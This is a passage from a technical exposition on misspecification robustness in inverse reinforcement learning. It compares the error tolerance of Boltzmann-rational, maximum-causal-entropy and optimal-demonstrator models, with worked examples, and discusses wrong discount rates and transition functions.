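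For the other direction, suppose g(R) = f(t(R)), where t(R) is always equivalent to R. Every policy of g is then a policy of f. To check condition 1, suppose f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), and because f is unambiguous up to P, R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂). Since t(R₂) is equivalent to R₂, R₁ is equivalent to R₂. The other two conditions are assumptions of the lemma.

Under the lemma, the tolerable demonstrators are those who behave exactly as f predicts for somebody with an equivalent reward function. However they choose their actions, the learner can treat them as f-type demonstrators who want something slightly different, provided the difference does not matter under P.

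We can do this calculation for the two demonstrators from the start of this section. Let f be the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. Dividing every reward by ten divides every Q* by ten, so f(R/10) is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 0.1. Here t(R) = R/10, which preserves the policy order, so f tolerates this demonstrator under ORD. The distracted demonstrator, with β = 0.1 in y only, also behaves as f predicts for a different reward function, but t now shrinks the loss in y and doesn't change the gap in s0. This t preserves the best actions but changes the policy order, so f tolerates the distracted demonstrator under OPT but not under ORD.

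If g(R) = f(t(R)) and t(R) is not equivalent to R, then t(R) is a wrong answer that fits the data, so condition 1 fails. No other choice of t can change this, so when g is f applied to a transformed reward, checking that one transformation is enough.

To find the errors that a new model f tolerates, one first chooses P, which can be ORD, OPT or, if the learned reward will be used to compute one particular object, the ambiguity of that object. The next step is to find all the transformations that preserve P, which for ORD are combinations of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. After checking that f is unambiguous up to P, one applies f after each transformation t and collects the resulting models. Only transformations that change f's output produce errors for it to tolerate, since the others give f back. The result is a complete list of expressions f(t(R)), but translating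 these into a description of how a person behaves can be hard.

### What no wrong model can do

If f tolerates g, then g is itself unambiguous up to P. Suppose g(R₁) = g(R₂). Then some R₃ satisfies f(R₃) = g(R₁) = g(R₂), and R₃ must be equivalent to both R₁ and R₂, so they are equivalent to each other. Therefore, if a learner who knew g exactly could not infer the reward up to P from data generated by g, a learner using a wrong model cannot either.

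Optimal demonstrators, for example, behave identically whether the loss in y is 5 or 0.1, but these two reward functions have different policy orders. Any learner that gives one definite answer to each policy must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. No model can therefore tolerate optimal demonstrators under ORD, whether or not impossible data is excluded.

Failures also carry over to anything computed from a model's output. Suppose f does not tolerate g, although every output of g is possible under f, and let h be any further computation. Then h applied to f does not tolerate h applied to g. In the main case, f(R₁) = g(R₂) for two reward functions R₁ and R₂ that are not equivalent. Applying h to both sides keeps the outputs equal, and the reward functions are still not equivalent. If the failure is instead because f is too ambiguous, h cannot remove the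 ambiguity, and if it is because f and g are the same function, they remain the same after h is applied.

This result lets one proof cover many models. Boltzmann-rational and optimal policies can both be derived from Q*, so an error that ruins inference from Q* also ruins inference from either kind of policy. Tolerance does not carry over in the same way. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 tolerates β = 0.1 under ORD, but if h keeps only the most probable actions in each state, the result is a list of best actions, which is too ambiguous for ORD.

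### Mutual tolerance, and its limits

If f tolerates g and the two can produce exactly the same policies, then g also tolerates f. Conditions 1 and 4 are symmetric in f and g, condition 2 holds because the ranges are equal, and condition 3 holds for g because any model that f tolerates is unambiguous up to P. Models with the same range can therefore be grouped into families whose members all tolerate one another. The factorisation lemma shows that these families are consistent, because if one equivalence-preserving transformation turns f into g and another turns g into a third model, then applying both turns f into the third.

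When the ranges differ, tolerance can hold in only one direction. A demonstrator's noise might, for instance, grow with the stakes. Such a demonstrator finds the largest gap between a best action and any other action in the environment, divides all rewards by that gap, and then follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If there are no gaps, it chooses at random. In the example the largest gap is 5, so this demonstrator acts like a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 0.2. It takes a1 in s0 about 51 per cent of the time and the harmless action in y about 73 per cent of the time. These probabilities would stay the same if every reward were ten times as large.

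The ordinary Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 tolerates this stakes-adjusted model under ORD, because the two differ only by a positive scaling factor that depends on the reward function. The reverse does not hold. Under the stakes-adjusted model, the log-odds of one action against another never exceed 1, but an ordinary Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 has log-odds of 5 in y. A learner that assumed the stakes-adjusted model could not explain this demonstrator's data.

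### Why tolerance needs spare distinctions

Scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution don't change the stakes-adjusted model's policy, so the model's ambiguity is exactly ORD. This is ideal in one respect, because the demonstrator's policy reveals everything about the policy order and nothing else. But a model whose ambiguity equals P tolerates no error under P. Suppose f is such a model and tolerates some g. Then for any R there is an R' with f(R') = g(R), and R' is equivalent to R under P. Since f gives equivalent reward functions the same policy, f(R') = f(R), so g(R) = f(R). This holds for every R, so g = f.

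If f is unambiguous up to P and gives different policies to two equivalent reward functions, it tolerates at least one error. Let g swap the policies of those two reward functions and agree with f everywhere else. A learner that assumes f when the true model is g will mistake each reward function for the other, which does no harm because the two are equivalent.

The tolerable errors can be counted in a small case. By the factorisation lemma, g may assign to each R, independently, any policy that f assigns to some equivalent of R. Take four reward functions that form two groups of two under P. If f gives all four different policies, g has two options for each, which makes 2⁴ = 16 models. One of them is f, and the other 15 are errors that f tolerates. If f gives both members of just one group the same policy, 2² − 1 = 3 errors are left, and if it does so in both groups, there are none.

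So the less a model distinguishes among equivalent reward functions, the less error it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate at one point write that their result suggests the opposite, that less ambiguous models are also less robust. But as the count shows, among models that are unambiguous up to P, the less ambiguous ones can tolerate more error. A model that also merges reward functions that are not equivalent fails condition 3 and so tolerates no error. Distinguishing among equivalent reward functions does not protect against every kind of mistake, either. A model that is sensitive to scale can tolerate errors that look like a change of scale, but people's actual departures from the model may not look like that.

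Zero tolerance is a less serious flaw than it seems in a model like the stakes-adjusted one, because the result depends heavily on excluding data that are impossible under the model. A learner that compared only the ratios of the log-odds, not their overall size, would recover the right policy order from an ordinary Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The definition does not count this as tolerance, because the learner has gone beyond its model. When a model's ambiguity equals P, any error that never leads to a wrong inference must produce policies that are impossible under the model, so with enough data the learner could at least detect that its model was wrong.

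## Assuming a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator

A learner that assumes the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) model can recover as much about the reward as one that assumes Boltzmann rationality, and under ORD it tolerates the same sort of error, a wrong noise setting. But a learner that assumes either model misinterprets demonstrators who follow the other, sometimes badly enough to get the best action wrong. This happens because an MCE demonstrator values having several good options later.

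### The soft Bellman equation

An MCE demonstrator maximises discounted reward plus α times the entropy of its choices. Consider a single state, and suppose that the demonstrator already knows what each action a is worth, future entropy included. Call this worth q(a). The demonstrator then has to choose probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) q(a) + α H(p).

Let V = α log Σ exp(q(a)/α) and p*(a) = exp((q(a) − V)/α). The numbers p*(a) add up to 1, and q(a) = V + α log p*(a). Substituting this into the objective gives

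V − α Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p*(a) ).

The sum here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The demonstrator therefore has exactly one best choice, p*, and V is what that choice is worth. Applying this in every state gives the soft Bellman equation, which is the earlier equation for Q_soft rewritten for the values of states:

V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp( E[R(s, a, s') + γV_soft(s')] / α ), with the sum over all actions a.

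V_soft appears on both sides of the equation, so we need to check that only one function satisfies it. If two guesses at V_soft differ by at most d in any state, discounting shrinks the difference in each action's value to at most γd. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials changes by no more than the largest change in its inputs, so putting both guesses through the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. This step leaves solutions unchanged, so if both guesses are solutions, their largest difference is at most γ times itself, and it must be zero because γ < 1. Each state therefore has one soft value, and the demonstrator has one policy, which gives equally good actions equal probabilities.

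In the running example, a1 gives a reward of 0.2 in s0 and leads to x, where both actions are equally good. a2 gives no reward and leads to y, where one action has a reward of −5. With α = 1, a choice between two equally good actions adds log 2, about 0.693, to the soft value. The demonstrator has such a choice at every step in the end state, so that state's soft value is 0.693/(1 − 0.9) = 6.931 even though it never gives a reward. The soft value of x is the same. At y the choice adds only log(1 + e^−5), about 0.007, and the soft value is 6.245. After discounting, the difference in soft value between x and y is 0.618. The log-odds of a1 over a2 in s0 are then 0.2 + 0.618 = 0.818, so the demonstrator takes a1 about 69 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 55 per cent of the time.

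### From a policy back to a reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to run this calculation backwards. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v of states. Then π is the MCE policy for the reward

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')],

and v is its soft value. To check this, add γE[v(s')] to the reward, which leaves α log π(a | s) + v(s) for each action. Dividing by α, taking exponentials and summing gives exp(v(s)/α), because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution, and the resulting action probabilities are those of π. There are no other rewards of this type for π, since any reward that depends on state and action has some soft value v, and rearranging the policy formula then gives the equation above.

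The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Cao and colleagues considered only rewards that depend on the state and action. Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds only S'-redistribution to the ambiguity in the reward.

*Theorem.* The MCE model gives two reward functions the same policy exactly when some combination of shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other.

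The Boltzmann-rational model groups reward functions in exactly the same way, because its policy determines the optimal advantages A*, and these determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution. In the example, the policy's four free probabilities and the four values of v together determine the eight expected rewards.

Setting v to zero gives the simplest reward that explains a policy, α log π(a | s). The future is then worth nothing in any state, so a demonstrator with this reward would have no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted this way. This does no harm if the MCE model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that log π then gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward does. Someone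 who only wants to compare policies in the same environment can therefore measure how often the demonstrator chooses each action in each state and use the logarithms of those frequencies as the reward.

The formula works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whoever produced it. A learner that assumes the MCE model will therefore always find a reward that fits such a policy perfectly, but this may not be the demonstrator's actual reward if the demonstrator did not follow the MCE model.

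### Under ORD, only the entropy weight can be wrong

Shaping and S'-redistribution preserve the policy order, so the MCE model is unambiguous up to ORD and the factorisation lemma applies. Suppose that the model with weight α tolerates g. By the lemma, g(R) is the MCE policy for some reward function with the same policy order as R. That reward function is R after shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number c, which may be different for each R. Shaping and S'-redistribution do not affect the MCE policy, so g(R) is the MCE policy for cR. It maximises

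cJ(π) + α E[ Σ γᵗ H(π(s_t)) ] = c ( J(π) + (α/c) E[ Σ γᵗ H(π(s_t)) ] ).

The factor c outside the brackets does not change which policy is best, so g(R) is also the MCE policy for R with weight α/c. Conversely, a demonstrator with any other weight α' acts like one with weight α and reward (α/α')R, which orders policies the same way as R.

*Theorem.* Under ORD, the MCE model with weight α tolerates g if and only if g is a different MCE model with positive weight. g's weight may depend on the reward function.

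The proof that Skalse and Abate first published wrongly subtracts the entropy term and multiplies the weight by c instead of dividing by it, but neither error affects the theorem.

Suppose the demonstrator in the example has α = 0.5. It takes a1 in s0 about 74 per cent of the time and hardly ever takes the losing action in y. A learner that assumes α = 1 infers a reward of 0.4 for a1 and a loss of 10 at y. Both figures are double the true ones, so the learner ranks the policies correctly.

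The same argument applies to the Boltzmann-rational model, since shaping and S'-redistribution do not affect its policy either. Under ORD, it tolerates only Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with a different β, which may again depend on the reward function.

### A test for OPT

The factorisation lemma also gives a formal answer under OPT. For every R, g(R) must be the MCE policy for some reward function with the same optimal policies as R. Skalse and Abate did not state this condition as a theorem because they thought it was hard to express as an intuitive property of g.

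The inversion formula leads to a more usable version, which Skalse and Abate do not give. If g(R) gives every action some chance, α log g(R)(a | s) is one reward that explains it. Any other reward that explains it differs only by shaping and S'-redistribution and so has the same best actions. The factor α does not change the best actions either. The condition therefore becomes:

Under OPT, the MCE model tolerates g if and only if g differs from the MCE model, g always gives every action a positive probability, and, for every reward function R, the reward function log g(R)(a | s) has the same optimal policies as R.

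The surprisal of an action is −log π(a | s). It is near zero for an action the demonstrator almost always takes and large for a rare one. A policy is optimal for log π if it has the smallest total discounted surprisal, so an MCE learner treats that policy as best. The MCE model tolerates a demonstrator under OPT when that policy is also best for the demonstrator.

A Boltzmann learner treats the more frequent of two actions as the better one. Skalse and Abate prove that, under OPT, the Boltzmann-rational model therefore tolerates any other demonstrator who, in each state, gives every action a nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often, and nobody else. This rule applies to each state separately, whereas an MCE learner's tolerance also depends on what the demonstrator does in later states.

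### How the two models misread each other

Suppose the demonstrator in the example is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the learner assumes the MCE model. The demonstrator takes a1 in s0 with probability 0.55, chooses each action at x with equal probability, and takes the harmless action at y with probability 0.993. The table gives the total surprisal along each route.

| Route | Surprisal in s0 | Surprisal one step later, discounted | Sum |
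|---|---|---|---|
| a1, then either action at x | 0.598 | 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 | 1.22 |
| a2, then the harmless action at y | 0.798 | 0.9 × 0.007 = 0.006 | 0.80 |

Both routes go on to the end state, which adds the same 5.61 to each. Under the reward log π, a1 is worth −1.22 and a2 is worth −0.80, plus a common term. The learner therefore ranks a2 above a1, although a1 earns 0.2 more and the demonstrator takes it more often.

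The cause is the pair of equally good options at x. An MCE demonstrator would value having a choice between them, so it would favour a1 with log-odds of 0.618 even if a1 gave no reward. The actual log-odds are only 0.2, so the learner infers that the demonstrator dislikes something about a1. After shaping to make the two rewards comparable, the inferred reward matches the true one everywhere except at a1, where it is −0.42 instead of 0.2.

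Assuming a different α would not help, since α only scales log π. A more careful demonstrator would help, because with β above about 3.1 the extra 0.2 affects the data enough for the learner to get s0 right. But a demonstrator with a higher β and proportionally smaller rewards behaves exactly as before, so for every β there are reward functions that the learner gets wrong.

In the reverse case, a1 has reward 0 and a2 has reward 0.2, so a2 is best. An MCE demonstrator with α = 1 still values the choice at x. Its log-odds for a1 are −0.2 + 0.618 = 0.418, so it takes a1 about 60 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the more frequent action is better, and so wrongly infers that a1 is best.

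Either of these failures implies the other, because both models can produce every policy that gives all actions some chance, and when two models have the same range, tolerance holds in both directions or in neither. The shared range also means that both models fit the data from one environment perfectly, so those data cannot show which model is right. Watching the same demonstrator in a second environment could expose the mistake, since under the wrong model no single reward may explain both policies.

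In the first example, someone who acts on the learned reward goes to y, takes the harmless action there and forgoes only 0.2, when returns range from −4.5 to 0.2. Longer stretches of free choice can make the loss much greater. Suppose a1 gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state where the agent stays forever and both actions give zero reward. Action a2 gives zero reward and leads to another state where the agent stays forever, but where one of the two actions loses 5 every time. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes a1 more than 99 per cent of the time. To an MCE demonstrator with α = 1, though, the endless free choice after a1 would be worth 6.18 more than the alternative, after discounting. The observed log-odds are 5, so the learner infers that a1 gives a reward of −1.18. It would therefore choose a2, which the demonstrator almost never took, and give up a reward of 5.

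The MCE and Boltzmann-rational models agree when actions do not affect the next state. All actions in a state then have the same expected future value, whether it is computed with the soft or the ordinary value function, so an MCE demonstrator with weight α is a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1/α. The models disagree only when actions lead to states that differ in how much random choice they allow.

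**Errors that spread between states.** The same mechanism makes the MCE model sensitive to lapses that a Boltzmann learner can tolerate. Keep a1 at 0 and a2 at 0.2, and let the demonstrator follow the MCE rule with α = 1, except that when it reaches y it is unexpectedly distracted and takes the losing action 38 per cent of the time. An MCE learner takes the near-even choice at y as a sign that the demonstrator has some freedom there, and so expects it to have been more willing to go to y. The learner therefore attributes the demonstrator's preference for a1 in s0 to the reward, and infers that a1 is better than a2 by 0.22, when it is actually worse by 0.2. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with the same lapse at y would cause a Boltzmann learner no trouble under OPT, because that learner draws conclusions about s0 only from the choices made there.

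**Whether the learner is wrong.** In the reverse case, the learner is less clearly wrong if the MCE formula describes someone who responds to hidden payoffs, as in the economists' derivation. Having two good options at x is then valuable because the demonstrator can choose whichever has the higher hidden payoff at the time. If a1 has reward 0 and a2 has reward 0.2, taking a1 to x is better for this person by 0.418 on average. A Boltzmann learner that recommends a1 therefore gives good advice, provided the person makes the next choice themselves. An assistant that will make every choice without seeing the hidden payoffs should choose a2. OPT compares rewards as if the optimiser never sees these payoffs, so it counts the Boltzmann learner's answer as a mistake whoever makes the next choice.

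**Which model tolerates more.** In their first paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate ranked the MCE model between the Boltzmann-rational and optimality models in robustness. But the MCE and Boltzmann-rational models tolerate equally many errors. They have the same ambiguity, and the factorisation lemma allows the same transformations of the reward for both, so each error that one tolerates has exactly one counterpart for the other. The Boltzmann-rational model's advantage is that its tolerable errors under OPT are easy to recognise and plausible in people, who may well take the best action most often without following any particular formula. Nobody has an equally simple reason to expect the least surprising course of action overall to be the best one.

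### What a wrong noise level costs

A wrong entropy weight changes the scale of the learned reward. This matters when the reward is used to produce behaviour with a fixed amount of randomness, for example to predict what the demonstrator would do elsewhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds the effect of this error. Its experts follow the MCE rule over a fixed number of steps, and each expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper uses η, the inverse of α.

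If the learner assumes η and the expert's true value is η_E, the expert behaves as if every reward were η_E/η times as large. This is the rescaling in the ORD theorem. Villin and colleagues then judge the expert by the MCE objective, reward plus entropy, with the learner's η. By this measure the expert falls short of the best policy by at most

(η_E/η − 1)² × C,

where C depends on how strongly behaviour in the environment responds to the reward. Halving the mismatch cuts the bound to a quarter. In the running example with η = 1, the same measure gives a shortfall of about 0.0007 when η_E is 1.2 and about 0.006 when it is 2.

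This shortfall carries over to the learner. Villin and colleagues show that the policy computed from the learned reward is worse than the best one by at most a constant multiple of two terms: an estimation error that shrinks as data accumulate, and the expert's own shortfall, which more demonstrations do not remove. This is consistent with the ORD theorem, under which a wrong weight does no harm, because the two results use different measures. A learner that combines the rescaled reward with its own η reproduces the expert's level of randomness, which is wrong under the learner's own objective. If it ignored entropy and maximised only the learned reward in the same environment, the scale would not matter and the bias would disappear.

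Unlike the exact theorem, the bound allows for finite data and for experts who are slightly mistaken about the task, as long as one reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment under study. The proof requires the two sets of reward weights to differ by at most 1/R, where R is η times the largest feature size times H(H + 1), and H is the number of steps. In the paper's experiments, η is 20, the feature size is 1 and H is 100, so R is about 200,000. If the reward weights have length 1 and behaviour fully reveals them, the guarantee then covers an error in the noise level of at most about five parts in a million. Such proofs often need far stricter conditions than practice does, and the small losses in the running example suggest that this one does too. The ORD theorem has no such limit. Even if the assumed weight is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the learned reward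 ranks every policy correctly, given enough data to determine the demonstrator's policy.

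## Assuming an optimal demonstrator

A learner that assumes optimality takes the demonstrator to choose only the best actions. Of the three standard models, this is the simplest and the least tolerant of error. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no error and that, except in one very small kind of environment, it does not always reveal the policy order.

### Recording actions without their frequencies

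An optimal demonstrator can mix equally good actions in any proportion, so one reward function can have many optimal policies. Skalse and Abate argue that these proportions would not normally carry information about the reward, so they record only which actions the demonstrator ever takes in each state.

Each version of the optimality model assigns one such record to every reward function. The record must contain at least one action per state, and only best actions. Under the original reward, a1 is the only best action in s0 and y, while x and the end state each allow three choices (a1, a2 or both), so there are nine possible records. The full version includes every best action in every state. Skalse and Abate consider it natural, since an optimal agent might well choose among its best actions with equal probability. Every other version leaves out a best action for at least one reward function,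 as when someone always takes the same one of two equally good routes home.

*Theorem.* No version of the optimality model is unambiguous up to ORD unless the environment has one state and two actions. Only the full version is unambiguous up to OPT, and it tolerates no error under OPT.

### Too few records for the policy orders

A record consists of one non-empty set of actions for each state, so there are (2^|A| − 1)^|S| possible records, or 81 in the running example. But there are uncountably many policy orders, so some reward functions with different policy orders must have the same record.

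The records don't show how strong the demonstrator's preferences are. Shaping and S'-redistribution leave the optimal advantage A* unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a positive constant, so two reward functions have the same policy order exactly when one A* is a positive multiple of the other. The full version's record shows where A* is zero but not how the other values compare. Under the original reward those values are −0.2 in s0 and −5 in y, and the record would be the same if they were swapped.

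A few records do determine the order of the policies. If every action is a best action, all policies tie. If only one action in the environment is not a best action, policies that use it less rank higher. In the example, one record includes every action and eight leave out exactly one, so the full version determines the order for nine of the 81 records. Skalse and Abate mention similar cases and call them marginal.

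The exception for one state and two actions appears in their 2024 paper but not in their first. In such an environment, a policy is determined by the probability of a1. The return rises with that probability, falls with it or stays constant, so there are only three policy orders, and the full version distinguishes them. With three actions, rewards that have the same best action can order policies differently. For example, the first action is best under rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and under rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, but always taking the second action beats an even mix of the other two only in the first case.

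### One record for each set of optimal policies

In the full version, two reward functions produce the same record exactly when they have the same best actions, so its ambiguity equals OPT. All 81 records occur. A reward of 0 for the actions in a record and −1 for all others produces that record, because every state then has an optimal value of 0 and the best actions are exactly those in the record.

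OPT also has 81 groups, so a version that identifies the optimal policies must use each record for exactly one group. Skalse and Abate show that only the full version can do this. Suppose that, under the original reward, some version takes only a1 in x but both actions in the end state. Its record is then a1 in s0, x and y, and both actions in the end state. These are also all the best actions of a second reward function, which subtracts 1 for taking a2 in x and is otherwise identical. To distinguish the two, the version must drop an action in the end state under the second function. If it keeps a2 there, the new record is a1 in the first three states and a2 in the end state. But this is the only possible record for a third reward function, whose only best actions are those four, so the second and third functions share a record.

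The same argument works in any environment. Each attempt to avoid a clash removes at least one action, but every state must keep at least one. Eventually no more actions can be removed, and two reward functions with different best actions share a record.

Such a clash can be serious. A demonstrator who always takes the lowest-numbered best action takes a1 everywhere under the original reward, and would do the same if every reward were zero. A learner that assumes this rule may therefore infer zero reward everywhere, which would make the losing action in y look as good as the harmless one.

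The full version avoids these clashes but tolerates no error, because its ambiguity equals the standard. The learner infers that the actions in any record are the best ones, and if they are not, it returns a reward function with the wrong optimal policies. The stakes-adjusted model also had zero tolerance, but only because the definition excludes data that are impossible under the model. That condition makes no difference here, because every record is possible under the full version, so the learner will never see a record that contradicts its model.

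Skalse and Abate also consider a looser definition of tolerance, which lets the inferred reward differ from the true one by up to a chosen distance. They prove that, outside the one-state exception, the optimality model still tolerates no error if that distance is small enough. The full version leaves the order of policies so uncertain that the learner can exceed a small allowed error even when its model is correct.

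### A demonstrator who sometimes slips

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action some of the time, whatever the reward and the value of β. Its record therefore includes every action in every state, and the learner concludes that all actions are equally good. Every policy is then optimal under the inferred reward, even one that always goes to y and takes the losing action, which has a true return of −4.5.

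More data makes this failure more likely. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the losing action on about 0.7 per cent of its visits to y. The learner correctly regards that action as worse only until it sees the demonstrator take it. The chance that it has not yet seen this is about even after 100 visits and about one in 800 after 1,000. A more careful demonstrator would delay the failure but not prevent it.

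The reverse mistake, in which a Boltzmann learner watches an optimal demonstrator, usually does much less harm under OPT, as the discussion of impossible data showed. Skalse and Abate conclude that the Boltzmann-rational model is substantially more robust than the optimality model, which they say may not be surprising. Their theorem also shows that the optimality model does not make up for this by tolerating some other kind of error.

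### What zero tolerance does not rule out

Zero tolerance means that every wrong model does harm under at least one reward function, though not necessarily under all of them. For a given reward function, a learner that assumes the full version correctly identifies the best actions exactly when the demonstrator takes all of them and no others. Many imperfect demonstrators could do this for many reward functions.

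Suppose a demonstrator cannot notice differences in value of 0.1 or less, and so takes every action within 0.1 of the best. Under the original reward the gaps are 0.2 and 5, so it takes only the best actions. If the reward for a1 in s0 were only 0.05, the demonstrator would also take a2, and the learner would wrongly infer a tie. This is a failure under OPT, but it does little harm. Any action that is best under the inferred reward is within 0.1 of the true best, so acting on that reward loses at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 in total, and often much less. There is no such guarantee with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

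Ruling out reward functions that nobody has cannot make the full version tolerate an error under OPT. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model is unambiguous on the full set of reward functions and tolerates an error on a restricted set, then it also tolerates an error on the full set that is identical on the restricted set. The full version is unambiguous up to OPT and tolerates no errors on the full set, so it cannot tolerate any on a restricted set. But a restriction can remove the error itself. If all gaps were either zero or more than 0.1, the inattentive demonstrator would behave exactly like an optimal one. If the true reward function has this property with probability 0.95, the learner identifies the best actions with at least that probability.

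### How much the frequencies matter

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the harmless action in y more than 99 per cent of the time, but the records omit this useful information. The verdict might therefore seem to depend on ignoring how often the demonstrator takes each action.

Suppose the learner's model does specify frequencies, with the demonstrator choosing evenly among all best actions. Two reward functions still give the same policy exactly when they have the same best actions, so the ambiguity is still OPT and the model still tolerates no errors. But a 55–45 split in s0 is now impossible under the model, so the learner could notice that something is wrong. It could then treat the most frequent action in each state as the best. This would work for any demonstrator who takes a single best action most often, but the learner would no longer be assuming optimality.

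A model can tolerate some errors if the way it breaks ties depends on the reward. It might split ties evenly when all rewards are below 1 and 60–40 otherwise. It then predicts different behaviour for some reward functions with the same best actions, so by the factorisation lemma it tolerates some errors. But under each of these errors, the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for another reward function with the same best actions. So if frequencies count, an optimality model can tolerate a demonstrator who breaks ties differently, but not one who ever takes a worse action.

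Frequencies don't help with ORD either, since an optimal demonstrator with one best action in each state behaves the same way however bad the other actions are.

### Assuming a limit on the shortfall instead

Another approach is to assume only that the demonstrator does not do too badly, without specifying how it makes mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the user sets an upper bound on its shortfall, which is the best possible return minus the demonstrator's return, both measured under the true reward. The learner finds the feasible set, which contains every reward function that satisfies all the bounds. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, this is a linear programming problem. A bound of zero gives the older method, which assumes an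 optimal demonstrator. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, since otherwise the learner could satisfy any bound by shrinking them.

In the running example, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 has a return of 0.096 against an optimum of 0.2, a shortfall of 0.104. Under an alternative reward function that gives the 0.2 for a2 in s0 instead of a1, the shortfall is 0.124. Both reward functions need the same rescaling to meet the normalisation, so the shortfalls can be compared directly.

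| Declared bound | True reward | Rival reward | Same reward for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | excluded | excluded | allowed |
| 0.11 | allowed | excluded | allowed |
| 0.13 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The middle bound rules out the rival reward even though the demonstrator takes every action. A learner that assumed the full version of the optimality model would have failed on such behaviour. But no bound excludes a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good. To avoid such solutions, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward function under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline, such as random behaviour, by the largest average margin.

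Their theory requires the declared bounds to be true. Adding a demonstrator can then only shrink the feasible set, and never removes the true reward. They also prove that a group of demonstrators can be enough even if none is close to optimal, provided every badly wrong reward function violates at least one demonstrator's bound. Their sufficient condition requires the bounds to be nearly tight as well as true. It guarantees that the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward function. This is weaker than OPT, because other policies may tie with it.

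In one experiment, the demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one of them. The truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, though that method used the same fixed noise setting for every demonstrator. In another experiment, a small language model was trained on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators, each competent with one tool. With all five, the learned model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant reward would score.

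The user still has to choose the right bounds. When these are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This may be hard if the aim is to find out what somebody wants, since measuring a person's shortfall requires knowing their reward. A small error in a bound can also exclude the true reward. In the running example, this happens with a bound of 0.10 instead of 0.11, and there is no sign of the mistake because other reward functions still fit.

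## Assuming the wrong environment or discount rate

A behavioural model includes a transition function τ and a discount γ as well as a rule for choosing actions. The results for the three standard models cover the case where both τ and γ are correct. For example, the demonstrators that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates under OPT take the best actions most often, where "best" means best under the τ and γ that the learner assumes.

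The discount rate and the transition function τ are both easy to get wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely. An engineer can measure τ by trying out actions, but demonstrators plan with their own beliefs about where actions lead, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

*Theorem.* The following hold under OPT. If S'-redistribution with a model's own transition function τ never changes its policy, then the model does not tolerate the same model with a different transition function. If shaping with a model's own discount γ never changes its policy, and actions can affect where the agent goes, then the model does not tolerate the same model with a different discount.

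Both parts hold whichever τ or γ we use to judge whether two reward functions have the same optimal policies. They also hold under the stricter ORD condition. In the excepted case, every action in a given state leads to the same future, so the choice of action depends only on immediate rewards and the discount rate doesn't affect it.

All three standard models meet both conditions. The part about τ applies to more models than the part about γ, because Q* depends on the reward only through its expected value for each state and action. S'-redistribution therefore does not change Q* or any policy computed from it. Shaping shifts Q* by the same amount for every action in a state, so the part about γ covers only rules that such shifts don't affect. It would not cover a demonstrator who takes more care in states where Q* is high. Skalse and Abate expect the theorem to apply to most natural models.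 They found the result for γ quite surprising, since researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

### A wrong discount

Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of γ₁ and we compare reward functions using γ₂. We can shape any reward function R using γ₁ and a potential that equals X in one state s and 0 elsewhere. This adds γ₁X to the reward for every transition into s and subtracts X from the reward for every transition out of it. The learner's model gives the same policy for the original and shaped reward functions, so they fit the data equally well.

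Under γ₂, however, the added terms no longer cancel. They change the return of a policy by X(γ₁n − m), where

n = Σ γ₂ᵗ · P(the step taken at time t leads into s),

m = Σ γ₂ᵗ · P(the agent is in s at time t).

An agent in s either started there, with probability p, or entered one step earlier, so m = p + γ₂n. Substituting this gives a change in return of

X · n · (γ₁ − γ₂) − pX.

The appendix to Skalse and Abate's first paper has +pX where it should have −pX, as in the 2024 paper. This error does not affect the argument because the term is the same for every policy.

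The rest of the proof requires a state s that some policies visit more often than others. Suppose two actions in some state lead to different places. Take two policies that both reach that state and differ only in which of these actions they take there. If the policies visited every state equally often, they would leave that state equally often but go to different places from it, so their visit counts would differ after all, which is a contradiction. Their visit counts therefore differ for at least one state, which can serve as s.

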